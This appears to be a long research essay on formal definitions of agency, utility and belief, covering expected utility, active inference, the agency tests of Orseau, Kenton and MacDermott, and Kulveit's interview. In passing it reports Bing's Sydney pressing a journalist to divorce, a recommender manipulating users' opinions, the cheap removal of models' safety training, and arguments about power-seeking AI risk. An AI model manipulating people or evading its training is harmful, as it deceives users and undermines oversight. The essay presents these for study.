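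The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it yields a utility function but does not explain where beliefs come from. *Ground of Agency/Mindness* lists two other derivations, one by Leonard Savage and one by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which obtain both the probabilities and the utility function from the agent's preferences.

### "Behaves as if"

The theorem shows that such an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, but the agent need not have a utility function inside it. A drone could choose this way by looking up its move for each situation in a table that contains no scores. Its utility function would then be only an observer's description of its behaviour. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer such functions from how agents behave. An inspector who infers one for the drone can use it to predict what the drone will do, but can't assume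 that the software stores the function somewhere it could be edited.

A more serious objection is that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history. For example, suppose a drone circles a lamppost until its battery dies. We can define a function that assigns utility 1 to every trajectory in which the drone always makes the move its circling policy would make, and 0 to all other trajectories. The circling policy then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. The same construction works for every deterministic policy. So we learn almost nothing about what a system will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility over histories.

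This also weakens the usual argument for the axioms. Levine gives the example of an agent with cyclic preferences, which will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with, but less money. He suggests that competition may therefore select for agents that are well modelled as maximising something. But the agent has lost out only if it cares about what it ends up with, rather than enjoying the trading itself.

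One reply is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. If the drone's utility depends only on where it lands and how much charge is left, with more charge always better, a drone that flies in a circle and lands where it took off has made a mistake. Another reply is to count a utility function as an explanation only if it is simpler than the behaviour. "Yard good, road bad" is short, and it predicts what the drone will do above a street it has never visited. The lamppost function can't predict anything until someone supplies the policy it was copied from. I think both replies succeed, but they add conditions that aren't in the theorem. Someone who argues that advanced AI will seek power because it maximises utility therefore needs a separate reason to expect a utility function about outcomes in the world. Levine offers a reason for current systems, which is that developers train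 agents with an explicit numerical reward. But the trained agent may not adopt that reward as its goal.

### The trouble with completeness

Completeness is the easiest of the four axioms to doubt. Suppose the drone can take a quiet route that lasts 20 minutes or a noisy one that lasts 10, and it prefers neither. If it is indifferent between them, cutting a minute off the quiet route should make it prefer that route. But the drone may prefer 19 quiet minutes to 20 and still have no preference between 19 quiet minutes and 10 noisy ones. Its preferences then have a gap, and completeness fails. People seem to have gaps like this when they choose between careers.

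An agent with gaps in its preferences can have several utility functions instead of one, and it prefers one option to another only when all of them rank it higher. For example, a drone might have one function for speed and another for quietness.

The argument for completeness is that gaps in an agent's preferences also make it exploitable. The drone might swap the 19-minute quiet route for the noisy one, since it has no preference against doing so. It might then swap the noisy route for the 20-minute quiet one, which is worse than the route it started with. But the drone can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up, in which case it would keep the noisy route. So the cycle argument, which works for transitivity, doesn't work for completeness.

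A better argument concerns planning. Suppose the drone will receive one of two offers, each with probability one half. One scores +3 for speed and −1 for quiet, and the other scores −1 for speed and +3 for quiet. Considered alone, neither offer beats refusing on both counts. But a policy of accepting whichever offer comes has an expected score of +1 on both, so the drone prefers it to always refusing. If the drone can commit in advance, it will act as though it had settled on a rate of exchange between speed and quiet. This gives agents that plan ahead a reason to fill some of the gaps in their preferences. It doesn't show that they will fill them all, because accepting only the first offer and accepting either one remain incomparable policies. Whether gaps remain matters for safety because a system with no preference between being shut down now and being shut down later would have no reason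 to give anything up to bring about either.

### Belief as the lowest free energy

Levine objects that the utility framework assumes unlimited computing power. Applying Bayes's rule exactly requires summing over every possible state, and a drone that tracks 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion of them. The number of trajectories is far larger because it grows exponentially with the number of steps.

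Active inference replaces the exact belief with the best one from a family that is simple enough to compute. To say which is best, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution s stands in for another distribution r:

KL(r ‖ s) = Σ r(z) log [r(z) / s(z)]

The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It measures how much more surprised, on average, an observer who believes s would be than one who correctly believes r, when the data come from r. Surprise here is Shannon's surprisal, −log of the probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

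The agent can't compute the divergence from the exact belief directly, since it doesn't have the exact belief. It minimises the variational free energy instead:

F(q, x) = Σ q(z) log [q(z) / (p(x | z) q̄(z))] = KL(q ‖ exact belief) − log q̄(x)

Here q̄(z) is the predicted belief and q̄(x) is the probability the agent gave to the observation in advance. Since q̄(x) doesn't depend on q, making F smaller always brings q closer to the exact belief. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) traces the name "free energy" to Helmholtz free energy in physics, which has the same mathematical form and measures the energy in a system that is available to do work.

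After the drone sees grey ground, its free energy cannot fall below −log 0.26, which is 1.347 nats. If it keeps its old belief of 80 per cent yard, its free energy is 1.863 nats. A belief of 50 per cent yard lowers this to 1.427, and the exact answer of 31 per cent reaches the minimum. A drone that could only represent beliefs of 80 and 50 per cent would settle on 50. If it could represent every distribution, it would settle on exactly the belief that Bayes's rule gives, and the two frameworks would define belief in the same way.

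### A goal as a probability distribution

Expected utility and active inference look less alike in how they represent goals. In active inference, the agent has a goal distribution g, which gives the probability each observation would have if things went the way the agent likes. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37 °C, so it finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

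The agent scores each policy by its expected free energy, and lower is better:

G(π) = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ ; xₜ)

The first sum is the expected surprise of future observations, measured against g. The term I(zₜ ; xₜ) is the mutual information between the hidden state and the observation, which is the expected divergence between the agent's beliefs about the hidden state before and after the observation.

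We can turn this goal into a utility function by setting

u(τ) = Σ log g(xₜ)

If an observation's utility is the log of its preferred probability, minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. Converting utilities back into preferred probabilities means raising e to the power of each observation's utility and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to 1. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) makes this conversion from reward to preferences. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses expected free energy to design experiments while they are running, uses the same formula to go from preferences to reward. Under both conversions, the mutual information stays in the score as a second kind of preference, for learning things.

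### A worked example

A cat in an office building on a winter night has the goal distribution g(warm) = 0.9 and g(cold) = 0.1. The boiler heats either the east wing (probability 0.85) or the west wing (probability 0.15), and the cat doesn't know which. Under policy A, the cat stays in the lobby, which has its own heater and is always warm. Under policy B, it walks into the east wing, where it will be warm with probability 0.85 and will learn for certain which wing the boiler heats.

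A warm observation has a surprise of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats, and a cold one has a surprise of −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats. Policy A always gives a warm observation, so its expected surprise is 0.105 nats. Policy B's is 0.85 × 0.105 + 0.15 × 2.303 = 0.435 nats. The cat learns nothing about the boiler in the lobby, but visiting the east wing removes all its uncertainty, which is −0.85 ln 0.85 − 0.15 ln 0.15 = 0.423 nats.

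| | A: lobby | B: east wing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise against g | 0.105 | 0.435 |
| Information gained | 0 | 0.423 |
| Expected free energy | 0.105 | 0.012 |

If the night ends there, a utility maximiser picks A, because it can't do anything with the information. Active inference picks B.

According to *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024), expected free energy can also be written as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence of the expected observations from the preferred ones, and ambiguity is how uncertain the observation would be to someone who knew the hidden state. In this building the ambiguity is zero, so the 0.012 is the divergence of (0.85, 0.15) from (0.9, 0.1). Policy A scores worse because "always warm" is further from "warm nine times in ten", even though warm is the preferred observation. A designer who writes g(warm) =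 0.9 to mean "warm is much better" has therefore also set a target frequency.

### When information is worth having

The utility maximiser's lack of interest in looking depends on the night ending there. Suppose instead that the lobby is then locked and the cat must spend the next three hours in one of the wings. If it has stayed in the lobby until then, its best guess is the east wing, where its expected surprise is 0.435 per hour, for a total of 0.105 + 3 × 0.435 = 1.410. If it has already looked, it goes to the heated wing, and the total is 0.435 + 3 × 0.105 = 0.751. A utility maximiser that doesn't value information for its own sake now picks B as well.

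Wei argues that this holds in general. The best policy in a POMDP already collects information whenever it will improve later decisions enough to be worthwhile, but finding that policy takes a lot of computation. He compares it with a naive policy that plans as if the agent would never learn anything from future observations. A naive cat would plan to spend its three hours in the east wing whatever happened, so it would see no point in looking first. Standard active inference uses the same naive forecast of how beliefs will change but adds a reward for information, and Wei proves a bound on how far this reward compensates for the naive forecast. On his account, the reward is a way to approximate good planning with less computation. He warns that it can also distract an agent from its task, as it distracted the cat when the night was about to end.

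Part of the difference comes from how the word *policy* is used. Levine uses it for a rule that picks each action based on the history, while most of the active inference literature uses it for a fixed sequence of actions. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out that a score for fixed sequences can't represent how later actions would depend on later observations. For example, "Look in the east wing, then go wherever it's warm" isn't a fixed sequence, so the standard scheme can't count the better choice that follows as a benefit of looking.

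### Where the information term comes from

Supporters of active inference see the information term as an advantage over reinforcement learning, where researchers often add an exploration bonus by hand. They argue that an agent which minimises free energy now must also minimise the free energy it expects in future, and that curiosity follows from this.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute the derivation. They take the formula for variational free energy, apply it to a future time step and average over the observations the agent expects. The result differs from expected free energy because it uses the agent's belief after the observation instead of the belief before it. This reverses the sign of the information term, so an agent that minimised their quantity would seek what it prefers while learning as little as possible. Expected free energy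 equals their quantity minus the expected information gain, and they conclude that the information term is present "by construction". Without the subtraction, the east wing in the cat example would score 0.435, and the cat would stay in the lobby.

Others have tried to repair or replace the derivation. Kenny drops expected free energy and uses a single divergence for both perception and action. He also separates active inference from Karl Friston's free energy principle, the broader claim that everything living things do can be described as minimising free energy. He does so because the principle doesn't imply a precise formula for choosing actions. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) observes that existing methods usually minimise expected free energy with special search procedures, although under Friston's principle inference itself should determine the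 action. Perception and action minimise the same quantity in some versions of active inference, but not in the best-known one.

### The dark room

An agent that wants to avoid surprise might be expected to find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Suppose the office building has a cellar that is always cold. The cat would predict cold and observe it, so its surprise relative to its own prediction would be zero. By that standard, the cellar is as good as the lobby and better than the east wing.

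Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, which is written as a conversation. Friston answers that surprise depends on the agent's model. An animal that evolution has fitted to a rich environment expects one, so it finds a dark room surprising and leaves. Animals that live in caves have models that predict caves. If we measure the cat's surprise against g, the cellar scores 2.303, the worst of the three places.

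Christopher Thornton wasn't satisfied, arguing that the theory can accommodate any behaviour and becomes true by definition if it allows any model at all, but predicts that animals will behave very stupidly if it allows none. Friston accepted that the theory was tautological and compared it to natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. Andy Clark thought it was still unclear how much of the human mind the principle would explain, and how much depends on accidents of evolution and culture.

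Friston's answer deals with the dark room, but Thornton's complaint is the same as the lamppost problem. If we can choose the model freely, we can explain a cat that sits in the cellar as easily as one that leaves it, just as we can explain a drone that circles a lamppost if we can choose any utility function over histories. The goal distribution therefore has to come from somewhere else. The information term can't replace it, because a cat that wanted only information would explore until it had nothing left to learn, and could then settle in the cellar.

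### Preferences that look like beliefs

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, discussed with Daniel Filan where an animal's goal distribution comes from. Kulveit said that without some added source of preferences, an active inference system would explore a little and then try to make its surroundings more predictable. The original literature solves this with "fixed priors", a term he considers very unfortunate, which are expectations that the agent never revises. For example, if a person's body temperature drops, their brain keeps expecting the normal temperature, and the mismatch persists until they act to correct it.

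Kulveit guesses that evolution fixed a few simple variables of this kind and that people learn the rest. For example, someone who has lived through cold winters believes they will be wearing a jacket when they go outside, and this belief works like a goal because it leads them to pick up the jacket.

Filan objected that an agent should change its beliefs to fit the world but change the world to fit its desires. Kulveit agreed that beliefs and desires differ but placed the difference at the edge of the body, where muscles can act on a prediction and the light receptors in the eye can't. He thinks the machinery deeper in the brain could be much the same for both. From this he draws the testable prediction that people should be prone to wishful thinking. For example, someone who hopes to see a friend in a crowd should be more likely to mistake a stranger for them.

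This makes the word *belief* ambiguous, which matters for safety. If an active inference researcher reports that a drone "believes it will land in a yard", the sentence could describe the drone's map or its goal, and an inspector needs to know which. The same question arises for language models. Kulveit thinks that a model trained only to predict text has nothing like fixed priors, and that later training is meant to hold some of its beliefs fixed, such as what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted that these beliefs are very deeply embedded, because people can undo a model's safety training cheaply.

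Kulveit prefers active inference, though he said this may be partly aesthetic, and he doesn't claim it is the more fundamental language. He said one could describe its equations as reinforcement learning with extra terms for information. But he finds active inference more natural for the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, because that stage has no reward.

### What doesn't translate

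Levine's formula turns any goal distribution that gives every observation some probability into a utility function. The reverse works only if the utility is a sum over time steps and depends on observations alone. "Deliver the pizza before the coffee" depends on order, so it isn't such a sum. "The customer has the pizza" is about the hidden state, and a distribution over camera images is only a proxy for it. Filan made a similar point when he asked what would stop a brain that predicts "I am holding a cup" from looking at a picture of its hand holding one. Kulveit answered that such convincing pictures are rare in nature, though he granted that people might fall into these traps more often if they were easy to make. It is easy to make such pictures for a drone's camera. Some versions of active inference, such as the one in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, avoid the problem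 by defining preferences over states, but the agent then has to infer whether it has reached a preferred state.

Even where both conversions work, rescaling the utilities can change what the agent does. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, doubling every utility leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. But if we double the cat's utilities and convert them back, g(warm) rises to 0.988 and g(cold) falls to 0.012. The lobby now has an expected free energy of 0.012. The east wing has an expected surprise of 0.671, and subtracting the same 0.423 nats of information leaves an expected free energy of 0.249. So the cat now stays in the lobby instead of exploring, even though its preferences between warm and cold are the same as before by the economists' definition.

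The information term has a fixed size in nats, but the scale of the utilities is arbitrary, so the information term matters less as the utilities grow. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) examines the limit in which preferences become infinitely sharp. In that limit, if the agent knows how its actions change the world and its inferences are exact, standard active inference maximises reward one step ahead but not beyond, while a recursive version does so over longer finite periods. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) proposes constraining information and solving for the weight of the information term instead of fixing it in advance. Anyone who converts a utility function into a goal distribution has to set this weight somehow, because the utility function doesn't specify how much warmth the cat would give up to find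 out where the heat is going.

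## Defining an agent

An observer can find a utility function for almost anything, even a drone circling a lamppost, so having one isn't enough to make a system an agent. Researchers at DeepMind and their collaborators have proposed three stricter tests. All three draw on Dennett's intentional stance, but they differ on whether a thermostat is an agent.

### Goals against mechanisms

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways to explain what a system does. A device explanation gives the system's response to each input. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The device explanation is better for a falling stone, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. The agent explanation is better for a chess program and for the network that picks moves in AlphaGo,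 DeepMind's Go program.

The test needs a record of the system's inputs and actions, a set of candidate devices and a set of candidate goals. For each set, the observer works out how probable the recorded actions were, averaging over the candidates. Call the results M_d for devices and M_g for goals. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate goals were the four balloons, and the candidate devices based each move on the previous move and whatever lay directly ahead. The table gives the surprise of each path under each explanation, in nats. The explanation with the lower number is the better one.

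| What the triangle did | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On the direct path to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation leads by 6.85 nats, which makes the triangle about 940 times more likely to be an agent than a device. The result for the path with the change of target depends on whether the observer assumes that an agent can switch goals along the way. The figure of 30.3 includes that assumption. Without it, the figure is 92.1 and the triangle counts as a device. The random path fits neither explanation well, but the test allows only those two, so it gives a 92 per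 cent probability that the triangle is a device.

The choice of candidates causes problems more generally. Suppose the observer allows every device that a computer program could describe and gives shorter programs more weight. The observer can then redescribe any agent as a device by including a planner that works out the best action for a goal, which lengthens the program by a fixed amount. If the observer also penalises programs that take a long time to run, devices are penalised for time spent planning but agents are not, so almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising goals to compensate.

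### Changing what the actions do

A system's behaviour can also fit a goal by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. No rock could do more to reduce the flow, so a test that considers only what a system does might count it as an agent. But if the pipe were wider, the rock wouldn't change to fit. In contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. On this account, agents are roughly the systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects.

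The paper's simplest case is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it should switch to choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese probabilities stay the same but the mouse instead slips three quarters of the time.

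To run the test, an experimenter needs a list of variables and a way to change each of them, including the rules that connect them, such as how slippery the ice is. There are three steps:

1. Change one thing at a time, hold everything else fixed, and record what responds. The mouse's rule for choosing responds both to the ice and to where the cheese tends to be.
2. Repeat the change with the system's action cut off from its effects. If the response stops, the system was adapting because of what its action would bring about, and the action counts as a decision.
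3. Repeat it with the changed variable cut off from everything it affects. If the system still responds, that variable counts as a goal. The mouse ignores the ice once its position has no bearing on whether it gets cheese, so its position is only a means.

The resulting diagram labels the decisions and goals and shows which agent each belongs to. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available action and that the experimenter can tell them about each change.

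They apply the method to a content recommender in a thought experiment. To keep it from manipulating users' opinions, its designers reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of real clicks. An ordinary diagram of this system makes it look safe. But if the designers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to content would change the model, and therefore what the recommender learns to show. By this test, the recommender is influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

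The procedure fails when two agents have the same utility function, as a robot and the person it helps might, because the diagram then assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The definition also excludes systems that many people would call agents. Developers usually freeze a policy after reinforcement learning, so it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Training would have produced a different policy if the actions had had those effects from the start, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process, not the policy, as the agent.

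*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition for AI systems, on the grounds that it describes what a system does without requiring inner experience. Whether a language model meets the definition depends largely on what counts as letting the system know about a change. A deployed model's weights are normally frozen too. But Kenton and colleagues point out that one can tell a person about a change in ordinary language. One can also tell a language model this way. In the maze experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, for example, researchers could swap the effects of "left" and "right" and say so in the prompt. A model that then swapped its moves would have adapted without retraining.

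### Measuring how much a goal helps

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They object that the causal test depends on how someone draws the diagram. A diagram of the same mouse can include or omit separate variables for the rules, and the test finds an agent only if the diagram includes them.

Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the number of nats by which a goal improves predictions of the system's choices, compared with guessing at random. The inputs are a utility function, the system's policy or a record of its choices, and a way to try other policies in the same environment. For each level of success that is possible, the researchers construct the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume as little as possible about the system. In a single choice, this policy π_β picks action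 a in situation s with probability proportional to exp(β · U(a, s)). Here U is expected utility, and a higher β means that the policy picks the better action more reliably. The score uses whichever β predicts best:

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of actions and the average runs over what the system really does.

Suppose a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best β reproduces that rate, and the average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. This avoids the scaling problem in active inference, where doubling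 the cat's utilities changed what it did.

MacDermott and his co-authors tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where the wind pushes the walker one square towards a cliff 30 per cent of the time. The reward is +10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They first scored the best policy for each size of goal. The score fell from 37.8 for a goal of one square to 18.9 for a goal of four, because more policies reach a larger goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the walker was trying to. They then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the walker's behaviour. That score stayed between 32 and 36 for every size of goal, because the walker always headed for the nearest goal squares, which are a smaller target.

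They also made the walker move at random some of the time. When it did so 10 per cent of the time, it scored only 2.4 for the real reward but 26.1 for a utility function found by the search. When it did so 90 per cent of the time, both scores were below 0.1. The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 probably arises because the policies the measure uses for prediction make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this walker moved at random regardless of the cliff.

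The score depends heavily on which variables the utility function can include. If they include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as the lamppost drone does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model for goals about the text it writes would not be very informative. The variables have to include something the text affects, such as the model's position in a maze. They also have to include the user's instruction, because a model sent to a different square each time would otherwise look aimless. A low score doesn't show that a system has no goals, because the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to include.

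### One thermostat, three tests

A thermostat set to 20 degrees reads the room temperature every minute. It turns the connected device on if the room is below 20 degrees and off if the room is above. At first the device is a heater. Then an electrician mistakenly connects an air conditioner instead, which chills the room on cold days when it should be warmed. An inspector has 20 readings, ten below 20 degrees and ten above.

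Orseau and colleagues consider the ordinary thermostat a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near 20" are about equally simple. A version of their gridworld calculation gives the same result. As a device, the thermostat has two unknown rates: how often it turns the heater on when the room is cold, and how often it does so when the room is warm. If the observer treats every rate as equally likely, ten identical responses in either condition have a probability of 1/11, so M_d is 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. As an agent, the thermostat has only its error rate unknown, and 20 correct choices in a row have a probability of 1/21. If the observer is considering six goals, and the other five predict no better than chance, M_g is about 1/21 × 1/6 = 1/126. The thermostat is then 49 per cent likely to be an agent, compared with 85 per cent if the observer were considering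 only one goal.

After the rewiring, every choice the thermostat makes is wrong if the goal is a 20-degree room, yet the calculated probability is still 49 per cent. The calculation treats an error rate of 100 per cent as being as likely as any other, so 20 wrong choices in a row are as probable as 20 right ones. This matters less in the gridworld, where there are usually several wrong moves. If the observer rules out agents that are wrong more often than right, the probability falls almost to zero.

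The thermostat isn't an agent under the causal test, whichever way it is wired. In a nearly identical example from Kenton and colleagues, an existing thermostat behaves as before if someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the thermostat the maximum score of 0.69 per reading for the goal of 20 degrees. With the air conditioner, the thermostat scores 0.69 again, because a β far below zero predicts its choices perfectly. The measure therefore scores working against a goal as highly as working towards it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance.

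| | With the heater | With the air conditioner |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the thermostat is an agent | 49% | 49%, or almost 0 if agents must be right more often than wrong |
| Does it adapt when its actions have different effects? | No | No |
| How much the goal of 20 degrees improves prediction | 0.69 nats per reading | 0.69, or −0.69 with a sign for working against the goal |

The three tests agree if the inspector pools 20 readings from each wiring. The thermostat makes the right choice for a 20-degree room exactly half the time. If the heater and the air conditioner are equally strong, no value of β predicts its choices better than guessing, so the score is zero. The thermostat's two fixed responses still predict every reading, so the probability that it is an agent drops below one in a billion. The tests gave different answers before because two of them used only what happened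 under one wiring. MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending their measure to interventions like this rewiring, but leave that for future work.

### Agency relative to a frame

Including the designers changed the thermostat's result in one test, and the number of candidate goals changed it in another. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that something like this will happen with any test. They take four conditions for agency from earlier philosophical work and argue that an observer can't apply any of them without making a choice:

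- *Boundary.* An agent must be distinct from its surroundings. But when a person feels their way with a stick, the stick could belong to the person or to the environment.
- *Source of action.* An agent must produce its own actions. Whether it does depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model.
- *Goal.* One could say that a broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees has the goal of setting 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. The observer needs a rule for dismissing such goals.
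- *Adaptation.* A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule stays the same. The observer has to decide which kind of change counts.

They call a set of these four choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they say they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention picking the one that predicts or explains the most.

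If they are right, "is the thermostat an agent?" is an incomplete question, like asking how fast a train passenger is moving without saying relative to what. It is consistent to say that the thermostat is an agent if the boundary includes its designers but not if it includes only the box. Researchers can still share a definition of "agent relative to frame F", as long as they report F with their results.

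The extra parameter creates two problems, though. Physicists have formulas for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues offer none for agency. Researchers who choose their frame after seeing the results can also get almost any answer they like, for instance by letting the utility function refer to a model's own outputs. So a shared definition needs agreed rules for choosing frames. The choice seems less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues claim, because a safety inspector has good reasons to draw the boundary around whatever the manufacturer can recall or repair, and to care more about goals that concern people than about a rock's "goal" of rolling downhill.

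jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, had already denied that there is an observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. One commenter replied that this is true of every category. Another objected that even if nobody could be certain of the sky's colour, the sky would still have one. That is a fair point about the limits of knowledge, but it doesn't affect the argument about frames. Someone who knew every detail of the thermostat would still have to decide whether its designers were part of the system.

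### Is the intentional stance enough for alignment?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection to the same essay. He accepted the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by agency, but not as a basis for arguments about AI risk. These arguments predict that an AI system will do something new and disastrous after deployment, and usually explain this by saying that the system will be an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" only means a system whose behaviour people can predict by assuming a goal, calling the system an agent doesn't explain why it would cause a disaster. The predictions have worked in the situations observed so far, but none of those involved human extinction, so this success doesn't show that they would work in one that does. Shah thought the case for risk needed something else, such as facts about how the system works inside, trends in experiments,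 or evidence about what kinds of solution training tends to produce.

jbkjr replied that one can demand more of the assumed goal, namely that it also predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Finding such a goal takes assumptions about the system's design and training, which are the kinds of facts Shah had listed. On this view, those facts explain why the goal goes on predicting well, and the intentional stance remains the definition of an agent. It also makes clear what else the argument for risk has to establish. Shah agreed with all of this.

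The thermostat illustrates the objection. While it controls a heater, the goal of 20 degrees predicts every reading. An inspector who trusted that goal would expect the thermostat, if connected to an air conditioner instead, to leave it off on cold days, and would be wrong. Kenton and colleagues' test would have revealed the mistake, because it involves changing what the actions do. But the test can't fully answer Shah, because researchers can't safely give an AI system a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. They have to extrapolate from milder experiments, which requires knowing something about how the system works. MacDermott and colleagues also thought that reverse-engineering a network could identify its goals more reliably than watching its behaviour, though in 2024 they considered such methods too immature.

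### Agents made of agents

Many agents contain other agents. Kulveit gave Filan the examples of a company, with its departments and employees, and his own mind, which he sometimes thinks of as several parts with different desires. He uses "agent" much as Orseau and colleagues do, to mean a system that can be described briefly and efficiently in terms of goals. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a physical description of the cat.

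Game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two companies or two countries. Kulveit complains that no comparable theory relates a group's goals to those of its members. If a cult has fully converted its members, they want whatever the cult wants and approve of what they are doing, so comparing utility functions reveals no problem. Yet Kulveit thinks they have lost some of their agency to the cult. He wants a theory that can describe both this loss and a family whose members are more capable because they belong to it.

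Kulveit considers two existing formalisms and finds both inadequate. Social choice theory describes how a group combines its members' preferences, for example by voting. The outcome is something like a contract, but Kulveit wants it to be another agent, which could itself belong to a larger one. Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI developed, are a flexible way to divide the world into an agent and its environment. But the objects in them have no goals, so one can't use them to write "the company wants its employees to be more loyal".

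Kenton and colleagues' diagrams partly address this. One example is an actor-critic system, in which the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and the actor chooses an action based on those estimates. A detailed diagram shows two agents. The critic aims for accurate estimates, and the actor aims for whatever the critic rates highest. A diagram with fewer variables shows one agent, which is trying to influence the reward. Both diagrams are accurate, so a system can have an aim that neither of its parts has. But the method would fail on the cult, as it did on the robot and the person it helps. Members who all share one goal would appear as a single agent, and the diagram would contain no separate members for the cult to exploit.

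A later proposal, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, describes an agentic system through the interactions among humans, AI agents and their environment. It relies on Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency, which gives a way to decide whether a system adapts but doesn't relate the system's goals to those of its parts.

Kulveit thinks AI makes the gap more serious. An AI system's developer, its users and the state may want different things from it, and if nobody specifies how to combine these wishes, the system will combine them in a way nobody chose. His example is Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to persuade a New York Times journalist to get divorced. Microsoft had told it to be engaging, and the journalist may have wanted a juicy story, so even this behaviour arguably served somebody's wishes.

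He also worries about companies and states that gradually hand their thinking over to AI. A company could remain an agent while the people in it had less and less influence over its actions. If its behaviour stayed the same, an inspector who applied the three tests to the company as a whole would get the same results before and after the handover.

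## Defining belief

The formal frameworks treat a belief as a probability distribution over hidden states of the world, but they provide no way to find out which distribution a given machine has, or whether it has one. Researchers have tried three approaches. Some study what a system does, because a system that chooses well in enough different situations must be responding to facts about the world, and an observer can infer those facts from its choices. Others look inside the system for a state that represents the world and guides its behavior. The simplest approach is to count whatever a system asserts as a belief.

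These definitions can give different results for the same system. A hospital program might prescribe exactly as someone who knew the cure rates would, without storing any cure rates. It might store the right rates but prescribe badly because of a fault in its planning. Or it might report one rate to doctors and prescribe based on another.

### Working out a belief from choices

Suppose an illness has two forms. A variable Z is 1 for patients with one form and 0 for patients with the other. Treatment A cures 80 per cent of patients with Z = 1 and nobody else, and treatment B cures 40 per cent of patients with Z = 0 and nobody else. The program can't observe Z, and its utility is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. An experimenter controls how common the two forms are and gives the program the probability α that Z is 1.

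Treatment A then works with probability 0.8α and treatment B with probability 0.4(1 − α). These are equal when α = 1/3, so the best policy is to prescribe B below that point and A above it. Levine uses a similar example to explain how choices can reveal a world-model. An observer who doesn't know the cure rates, a and b, can vary α, see the program switch treatments at α = 1/3, and solve aα = b(1 − α) to get a/b = 2.

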